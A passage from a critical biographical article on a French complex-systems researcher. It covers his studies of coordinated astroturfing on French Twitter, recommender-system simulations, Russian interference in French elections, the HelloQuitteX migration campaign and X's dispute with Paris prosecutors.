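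They first linked two accounts if, at least three times, both had retweeted the same message within 60 seconds of each other. They then calculated what share of each community was part of the resulting network. The share tended to be higher in the communities at the political extremes, and in most communities it rose as the first round approached. Some of this may reflect how active people were, since people who retweet more will coincide more often by chance. Members of the community around the far-right candidate Éric Zemmour made 45 retweets each on average, compared with 19 in Macron's.

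Identical tweets are harder to explain by chance. A retweet credits the author, but when many people post the same words as their own, they hide the source and make the message look more popular than it is. Chomel and colleagues collected every text that at least five users had posted word for word, and ranked users by how many of these texts they had posted. The top 100 all belonged to Zemmour's community, as did 257 of the top 500. Another 213 had no political label, partly because the method cannot classify an account that never retweets.

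The researchers ran the same search on their data from the 2017 election. Only one text had appeared more than 1,000 times in that election, while 26 texts did in 2022. The number of texts posted more than five times rose from 2,975 to 26,489, and the number of users involved rose from 1,101 to 6,507. The 2022 collection was larger, with 160 million items against 60 million, and it tracked thousands of keywords rather than a few dozen. These differences probably account for some of the ninefold increase in repeated texts but are unlikely to account for all of it.

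Finally, the researchers compared images and videos from the last four weeks of the campaign. A neural network turned each image into a list of 512 numbers, which let them find copies even if they had been cropped or lightly edited. Accounts in Macron's community posted most of the images linking Le Pen to Vladimir Putin, and more than 60% of the retweets came from outside that community. The far right replied with 254 posts showing Macron with Putin, which received 20,906 retweets. By contrast, hundreds of posts praising Macron's environmental record got over 95% of their retweets from his own supporters.

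Coordination is not always deceptive or automated. One cluster of more than 1,000 accounts was promoting environmental petitions and fundraising, and a standard bot detector classed about a third of them as probable bots and half as probably human. Chomel and colleagues admit that nobody knows how much coordination an honest group of enthusiasts would produce. They checked the most suspicious accounts by hand and found signs of intent to deceive in almost all of them, such as fake identities or posts that users repeatedly deleted and reposted.

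A separate investigation by ISD, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, supports their conclusion about Zemmour. *How Eric Zemmour's election campaign used petitions to distort online support* reports that his campaign team ran an inauthentic operation across Twitter and Facebook. His Twitter community had more than three times as many accounts as Le Pen's, but he won only 7% of the vote in the first round, while she went through to the second. Chomel and colleagues argue that his online presence inflated his media coverage and so widened the space for far-right ideas. That may be true, but they did not measure media coverage or public opinion.

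### How many communities?

In *Political Communities on Twitter* (2022), Abdine, Guo and colleagues at the École Polytechnique studied the same election without the Politoscope. They collected 62.6 million tweets between February and April 2022 and found seven communities, whereas Chomel and colleagues had described nine. Both teams treated plain retweets as approval and used the Louvain algorithm, so their agreement on the main camps does not show whether those choices were sound.

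Abdine and colleagues named their communities after the hashtags that members used, and six of the seven matched a candidate. The seventh, with 12,428 accounts, shared slogans against Macron but had no candidate. Chomel and colleagues found no such group. Their largest community, with 39,330 accounts, is named after Dupont-Aignan, though they describe it as a loose group of vaccine critics, conspiracy theorists and opponents of the Covid health pass. The two communities probably overlap a good deal. If so, naming a community after a leader in it can make people who share an opponent look like one politician's supporters.

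Abdine and colleagues classed about 18% of the accounts in Zemmour's community as bots and 17% of those in Macron's. This difference is too small to explain why Zemmour's supporters dominated the identical tweets, which fits Chomel and colleagues' view that real people carry out much of astroturfing.

### Who influenced whom

In 2025 Chavalarias returned to the 2022 data with Ixandra Achitouv, a colleague at the institute, to ask whether activity in one community caused activity in another. They used 288 million tweets from September 2021 to December 2022 to count each of eight communities' daily tweets on each of eleven topics, such as health or immigration. They then studied how the resulting 88 series changed from day to day.

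Two series can rise and fall together without either affecting the other, so the researchers used convergent cross mapping, a test that the ecologist George Sugihara and colleagues introduced in 2012. It looks for traces of a cause in the record of its effect. Sea temperature affects fish, for example, so scientists can estimate past temperatures from a long record of fish numbers, but not fish numbers from a record of temperatures.

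To apply the test to two communities, a program takes a short stretch of one community's series and finds the three most similar stretches elsewhere in it. It then averages the other community's values at those three times to get an estimate. If the estimates correlate well with the other community's actual values and improve with more data, the researchers infer a causal link. Achitouv and Chavalarias treated a correlation above 0.5 as strong influence.

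By this standard, the Macron and Mélenchon communities influenced each other. Zemmour's community influenced the most others, and none influenced it. The effects were strongest after two or three days, and communities influenced one another most on health and foreign policy.

The reported direction of these links may be wrong. In Sugihara's test, a researcher who suspects that A influences B tries to recover A from B's record. The preprint describes both this procedure and its reverse, in which the researcher recovers B from A's record. The version of *Unveiling political influence through social media* published in *Frontiers in Political Science* in October 2025 describes only the reverse. If the calculations followed that description, the arrows point the wrong way, and Zemmour's community was following the others instead of leading them. The code is public, so other researchers can check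 which procedure was used.

Even with the direction settled, shared causes can make the test misleading. Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, a little over six weeks before the first round, and the war became a major subject of the campaign. If some communities reacted faster than others, the slower ones could appear to be following them. Gaumont and colleagues had also found that political Twitter has a weekly rhythm, which makes any two series easier to predict from each other. The results also change with the threshold. The community of the conservative candidate Valérie Pécresse has no influence at 0.5 but some influence on foreign policy at 0.4.

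The test can therefore identify pairs of communities whose activity seems connected and worth a closer look, but it cannot rule out that both were reacting to the news. "Influence" here means only a change in how many tweets a community posts on a topic, whatever those tweets say, so someone who posts ten angry replies to Zemmour counts as influenced by him.

### *Toxic Data*

Chavalarias made his broader case to general readers in *Toxic Data*, published by Flammarion in 2022. He argues that the design of the platforms and the organised actors who exploit it together distort democratic opinion.

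His research with Gaumont, Panahi and Chomel gives good evidence that organised groups were active on French Twitter, and that by 2022 some of them were faking popular support on a large scale. The evidence that they changed what voters thought is much weaker, and Zemmour's result is a reason not to assume it. Testing the claim about design would require a different kind of data, because the Politoscope recorded what people posted and shared but not what Twitter's recommender system had shown them beforehand.

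## Platform algorithms and the dispute with X, 2023 to 2026

Outsiders knew little about how Twitter's recommender system worked, so Chavalarias, Panahi and Paul Bouchaud built a simulated Twitter in which they could change the recommender and observe the effects. Bouchaud was a colleague of Chavalarias at the Complex Systems Institute and the CAMS. The three first described the model in a preprint, *Can Few Lines of Code Change Society* (2023). The *Journal of Artificial Societies and Social Simulation* published it the next year as *Can a Single Line of Code Change Society* (2024).

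### A simulated Twitter

Like the metamimetic games, the model consists of agents that influence one another, but here the agents start with opinions and habits estimated from real accounts. The retweet map for autumn 2021 was roughly a ring, with the political camps spaced around it, so the researchers gave each agent a position on a circle running from −1 to 1, with the two ends joined. An agent at 0.9 is therefore 0.2 away from one at −0.9, and no two agents can be more than 1 apart.

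Each step of the simulation is one day. An agent publishes some posts, scrolls through a feed from the accounts it follows, reads a few posts and shares some of those. The researchers based the amount of posting and sharing on the 110,000 most active users of that autumn. They found that the chance of sharing a post falls roughly exponentially as the author's opinion gets further from the reader's. In one set of simulations, an agent that reads a post is certain to share it if the author has the same opinion, but the chance drops to about 37% at an opinion distance of 0.2 and 14% at 0.4.

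Sharing a post also moves the agent's own opinion:

o_i ← o_i + λ_i (o_j − o_i)

Here o_i is the agent's opinion, o_j is the post author's opinion, and λ_i measures how easily the agent changes its mind. With λ_i = 0.1, an agent at 0.2 that shares a post from an author at 0.4 moves to 0.22. A program found this formula by searching through combinations of arithmetic and trigonometric functions for the best fit to the Twitter data. Other modellers were already using the same rule.

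Each agent keeps a disagreement score for every account it follows. If the score passes 0.5, the agent drops the account and follows a contact of one of its contacts instead. For each post it reads from the account that day, the agent adds the distance between their opinions to the score. It then multiplies the total by 0.9 so that old disagreements fade. If an agent reads one post a day from an author whose opinion is 0.3 away from its own, the score is 0.27 after the first day and 0.51 after the second, so the agent stops following that author.

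Finally, the agents have a negativity bias, meaning they are more likely to stop at a negative post than at other posts. The researchers estimated how negative each political camp was by running a language model over 190,000 tweets from 500 users.

### What changes when the feed maximises engagement

The simulated recommender system learns from past behaviour to predict how likely an agent is to share each post, and ranks the likeliest first. It is not programmed to favour negative posts, but if agents stop at them more often, they also share more of them, and the system learns to show them more. Chavalarias calls the result "algorithmic negativity bias", a term from *Toxic Data*.

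The researchers compared three versions of the system with a feed that shows the newest posts first. They ran all four for a simulated month on the real network of accounts.

| Feed | Information used to rank posts | Negative posts | Separation of opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological | Time of posting | No overexposure | Baseline |
| Negativity | Tone of the post, and how many negative posts the user has shared | 26% more than in the chronological feed | Same as baseline |
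| Popularity | Popularity of the post and its author, and how often the user has shared that author | Some overexposure | Higher |
| Combined | All of the above | Some overexposure | Higher |

"Separation" here means that opinions within each community became more alike while the communities moved further apart. It appeared only when the system used popularity data, which included the user's own history with each author. Chavalarias and colleagues conclude that regulators should examine what data a recommender system receives and perhaps ban some kinds.

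The 26% figure is an average for the version with the largest effect. The preprint also reports that some users saw over 300% too much negative content, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because the most extreme cases were about as common without an algorithm as with one. In the chronological feed, 3.1% of users had a feed more than 3.5 times as negative as the full set of posts available to them, compared with between 2.6% and 3.6% under the three ranking systems.

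Twitter's recommendations had already shaped the real network for years, so the researchers ran a second set of simulations on an artificial network to see how communities form from scratch. It had 25,000 agents, a few of which started with many followers. After two months, all three ranking systems had produced more sharply divided communities than the chronological feed had. Under these systems, agents that posted only negative messages were more than twice as common among the 1% most popular as in the whole population, and agents that never posted a negative message were no longer in that top 1%.

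Negative agents also gained influence in the chronological feed, because the other agents stopped at their posts more often, but they gained less there. In the model, the problem therefore comes from both user behavior and technology, since ranking amplifies a preference that the agents already have. This is hard to reconcile with the preprint's statement that, unless the companies prove otherwise, "this is not a user behavior problem but a technology problem".

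### How far the simulation reaches

Chavalarias and colleagues write that maximising engagement "necessarily" overexposes users to negativity. Their model supports this claim, since the effect appeared as soon as agents had any negativity bias, and the strength of the bias made almost no difference. Whether the claim holds for Twitter depends on how closely the model resembles the platform. The researchers inferred from leaks and company announcements that platforms maximise engagement, but they did not know which data Twitter used or what other goals it had. The combined system reproduced how often real users retweeted their favourite accounts, but none of the four feeds reproduced occasional retweeting.

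The agents' opinions change only when they share a post, so news events, conversations and television debates cannot affect them. After thirty simulated days, more than three-quarters of the opinions were within 0.05 of the real ones. That standard is easy to meet for people whose opinions hardly changed, and demanding only for those who changed their minds. For the larger shifts, the error was under 25% in more than 60% of cases.

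The limit for unfollowing is also partly a guess. With the values given above, an agent that reads one post a day from an account will eventually drop it if their opinions differ by more than about 0.06, which is a very low tolerance. The researchers got the same general results with other values, and they published their code so that others could try different values too.

They also equate "negative" with "toxic" rather quickly. Their language model sorted tweets by tone, and a tweet that mourns a death or criticises a budget can be negative without harming anyone. Their finding that "toxic" users gain power is therefore about users who post negative messages.

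Other research broadly supports this. Kellogg Insight's *Can we take the doom out of scrolling* reports research in which an engagement-based algorithm amplified toxic and moralising content and made users think politics was more polarised. An alternative algorithm that held back extreme users reduced divisive content, and people enjoyed the platform more. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) uses a separate model and a different method to reach the conclusion in its title. But people can perceive more polarisation without their opinions changing, and two models can agree because they share an assumption.

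### Russia and the 2024 election

Chavalarias's next prominent study was about deliberate manipulation, whereas the simulation concerns harm that can occur without anyone intending it. In June 2024, President Macron dissolved the French parliament after the far-right National Rally beat his party in the European elections. On 30 June, the day of the first round of the snap election, Chavalarias published an analysis of Russian interference on X, the platform Elon Musk had renamed from Twitter the year before.

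He argued that the Kremlin wanted to make opposing political communities lose elections, and that its main obstacle in France was the "republican front", in which rival parties cooperate in the second round to keep the far right out. According to a Euractiv report, *Russia targets social media during French legislative campaign*, he called this front the last hurdle before a "pro-Putin party" came to power. Conspiracy Watch, a French observatory of conspiracy theories, covered the study sympathetically and described the Kremlin's aim as fracturing political and social consensus.

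There is independent evidence that Russian operators were targeting France at the time. Roussel's *Fool me once* documents a Russia-aligned operation that was posting in French on X that June. DFRLab's *Operation targets French snap elections using AI-generated content* (2024) describes another operation, probably Russian, that used a language model to rewrite news articles with a more conservative slant. The signs of that operation came from websites and the messaging service Telegram, which a study limited to X would not cover.

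It is harder to establish that these operations made any difference. The republican front held in the second round a week later, and the National Rally came third in seats. The outcome Chavalarias feared did not happen, so it cannot count as evidence that the interference was powerful. The interference may still have done harm, but nobody knows how people would have voted without it.

### Does it matter if few people see the fakes?

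The same question returned in the summer of 2026, ahead of the presidential election due in April 2027. Meduza's *How Russia is impersonating French news outlets* (2026) describes operations against three politicians who support Ukraine: Édouard Philippe, Raphaël Glucksmann and Gabriel Attal. The Russian network Storm-1516 spread false claims about Philippe's health. A counterfeit news site published an article about Glucksmann, accompanied by a video with a cloned voice. A second operation, Matryoshka, made eight fake videos about Attal in the style of outlets such as *Le Monde* and France 24. Meduza calls the stories fairly crude and easy to debunk.

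Hardly anyone saw the fakes directly, according to RTL's *Ingérences russes* (2026), although the French media covered them widely. Five days later, RTL's *Les ingérences russes s'invitent dans la campagne de 2027* (2026) took up the view that publicising such attacks is counterproductive. Journalists who bring a fake to many more people than its makers could reach may be helping those makers. In their study of the 2017 election, Chavalarias, Gaumont and Panahi had given a similar warning about broadcasting corrections.

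Such stories can reach a large audience, however. According to The Economist's *How France learned to fight Russian disinformation* (2026), a fabricated story about Macron, published in February 2026 under the stolen name of a *Le Parisien* reporter, received more than a million views before the site closed later the same day. Viginum, France's foreign-disinformation watchdog, attributed it to Storm-1516 too. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic affairs, considers the reach of the summer's campaign limited but the choice of targets clear evidence of intent. Glucksmann thinks the aim is to create general suspicion, so that people assume the accusations must have some basis.

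View counts are a good test of whether fakes persuade large numbers of voters, but a poor test of Chavalarias's claim that Russia tried to turn existing political communities against one another in 2024. Such an operation could work through a few committed activists who pass the message on in their own words. But then defenders of the claim need some other measure of success, such as a shift in how communities treat one another that began with the Russian accounts, because otherwise low reach can never count against the theory.

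### HelloQuitteX

By the end of 2024, Chavalarias was also trying to help people leave X. He and about thirty others created HelloQuitteX, a campaign whose name plays on Hello Kitty. They timed it for 20 January 2025, the day of Donald Trump's second inauguration, because Musk was Trump's ally. "Many users are trapped on X by their audience," he said in Dawn's *App to ease path of users who want to quit X*. Some feared losing their sources of information or their followers.

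A platform's early lead is hard to undo, as with the growing networks in Chavalarias's essay on von Foerster and Snowden. Someone who leaves on their own loses contacts, even if everyone would be happy to move together. The campaign's tool, OpenPortability, was meant to let users do that. The Complex Systems Institute developed it with volunteers as free software.

From December 2024, according to a HelloQuitteX release (2025), users could link their X account to accounts on Bluesky or Mastodon, two smaller networks, and upload lists of their followers and the people they followed. OpenPortability matched these lists with those of other participants. If Alice followed Bob on X and both had registered accounts on Bluesky, it could reconnect them there. It could not help if Bob had no Bluesky account, as ISC-PIF's *General principles* explains, so its value to each user depended on how many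 others joined. In the release, dated 7 February, HelloQuitteX announced that the campaign had entered its second phase, reconnecting users.

By Chavalarias's count, more than 5,000 people and organisations had signed up shortly before the inauguration. He told the news agency AFP at the time that incoming connections had risen from one million to four million a day (eNCA, *Numbers using 'QuitX' service swell before Trump inauguration*). A connection is a link between two accounts. A user with 500 contacts on each list contributes 1,000 connections, so four million could come from 4,000 such users. The figures also do not show how many people left X, since users did not have to close their accounts.

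OpenPortability was also a research tool. According to ISC-PIF's *Research project*, the institute developed it partly because researchers were finding it difficult to get data from X. It let them map the networks of people who wanted to move and study the platforms attracting these people. The campaign and the research therefore depended on the same users and data. HelloQuitteX was open about its political purpose and said that X lacked a neutral feed, working moderation and independence from political power.

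### X's accusation

The French investigation of X began in January 2025, the same month as the campaign, when a member of parliament and a senior official at a public institution reported their concerns about the platform's algorithm to the cybercrime unit of the Paris prosecutor's office. On 9 July, prosecutors referred the case to the gendarmerie, one of France's two national police forces. Digital Policy Alert's *General Directorate of National Gendarmerie announced investigation into X* notes that findings from French researchers and public institutions supported the referral, but does not name the researchers. The suspected offences were tampering with an automated data system and fraudulently extracting data from it, both as part of an organised group.

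Later that month, X denied the allegations, called the investigation politically motivated and refused to comply with the authorities' demands. It said the authorities wanted access to its algorithm and real-time user data, and that two "experts", Chavalarias and Panahi, would examine the material. X said Chavalarias "spearheads the 'Escape X' campaign". According to its statement as quoted by LatestLY, Panahi had taken part in research with Chavalarias that showed "open hostility towards X". Escape X was an international campaign to leave the platform. Leave X, another group that joined the campaign, recommended OpenPortability in a post.

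Panahi denied any involvement in the investigation and threatened to sue X, according to Ars Technica's *Researcher threatens X with lawsuit after falsely linking him to French probe*. The article also corrects X's claim that the parliamentarian Éric Bothorel instigated the investigation, since prosecutors had already explained in January that they were acting on two reports. Bothorel defended the independence of the French courts, according to PhoneArena's *Musk and X won't cooperate with French authorities*. It is unclear whether prosecutors ever appointed Chavalarias or asked him to serve, or how he answered the charge of bias.

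By February 2026, when investigators searched X's Paris offices, the investigation had expanded beyond the algorithm to include sexual deepfakes, images of child abuse and the denial of crimes against humanity, according to PBS News' *Paris prosecutors raid X offices*. Some of these suspicions concerned Grok, the chatbot built into X. Prosecutors asked Musk and the former chief executive Linda Yaccarino to attend voluntary interviews on 20 April. X called the allegations "baseless", and Musk described the search as a political attack, as Lawfare reports.

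### Can a campaigner be an expert?

X had reason to object to Chavalarias, whatever its motives, because he might not have given it the benefit of the doubt if the results were ambiguous. He had publicly urged people to leave the platform, and a finding of manipulation would have vindicated his campaign. He had also argued, before anyone gave him access to the code, that platforms should have to prove their systems were not to blame.

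On the other hand, few researchers have studied French political Twitter for as long as Chavalarias, and people who study a product closely often form a view of it. A toxicologist who concludes that a chemical is dangerous and then campaigns against it is still an expert in toxicology. Disqualifying every researcher who has criticised a platform would also favour those who have never studied it or who depend on its cooperation for data.

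If prosecutors read a researcher's published work, X can read it too and hire its own specialists to challenge it. An examiner with private access to secret code and user data is much harder to check, so a prominent campaigner is a poor choice for that role, even if he would do the work honestly. Prosecutors could reduce this problem by appointing several examiners with different views or letting X's own experts repeat the analysis. X's stated case against Panahi was weaker because it rested on his research with Chavalarias.

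Chavalarias's simulation would also have been of limited use to the prosecution, because prosecutors were looking for tampering, whereas it models the effects of a company's ordinary optimisation for engagement. He and his co-authors stress that the harm need not be intentional. Either tampering or ordinary optimisation could fill a feed with hostile political posts, and prosecutors could determine the cause only by examining the code, the data and the company's internal decisions.

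### Present work

As of December 2026, Chavalarias still holds his posts at the CNRS and the CAMS and still directs the Complex Systems Institute. He and Achitouv have continued to analyse the Politoscope's Twitter data from the 2022 campaign. The Politoscope stopped recording too early to cover the 2027 presidential campaign. The institute designed OpenPortability to support research on Bluesky and Mastodon, which compete with X.
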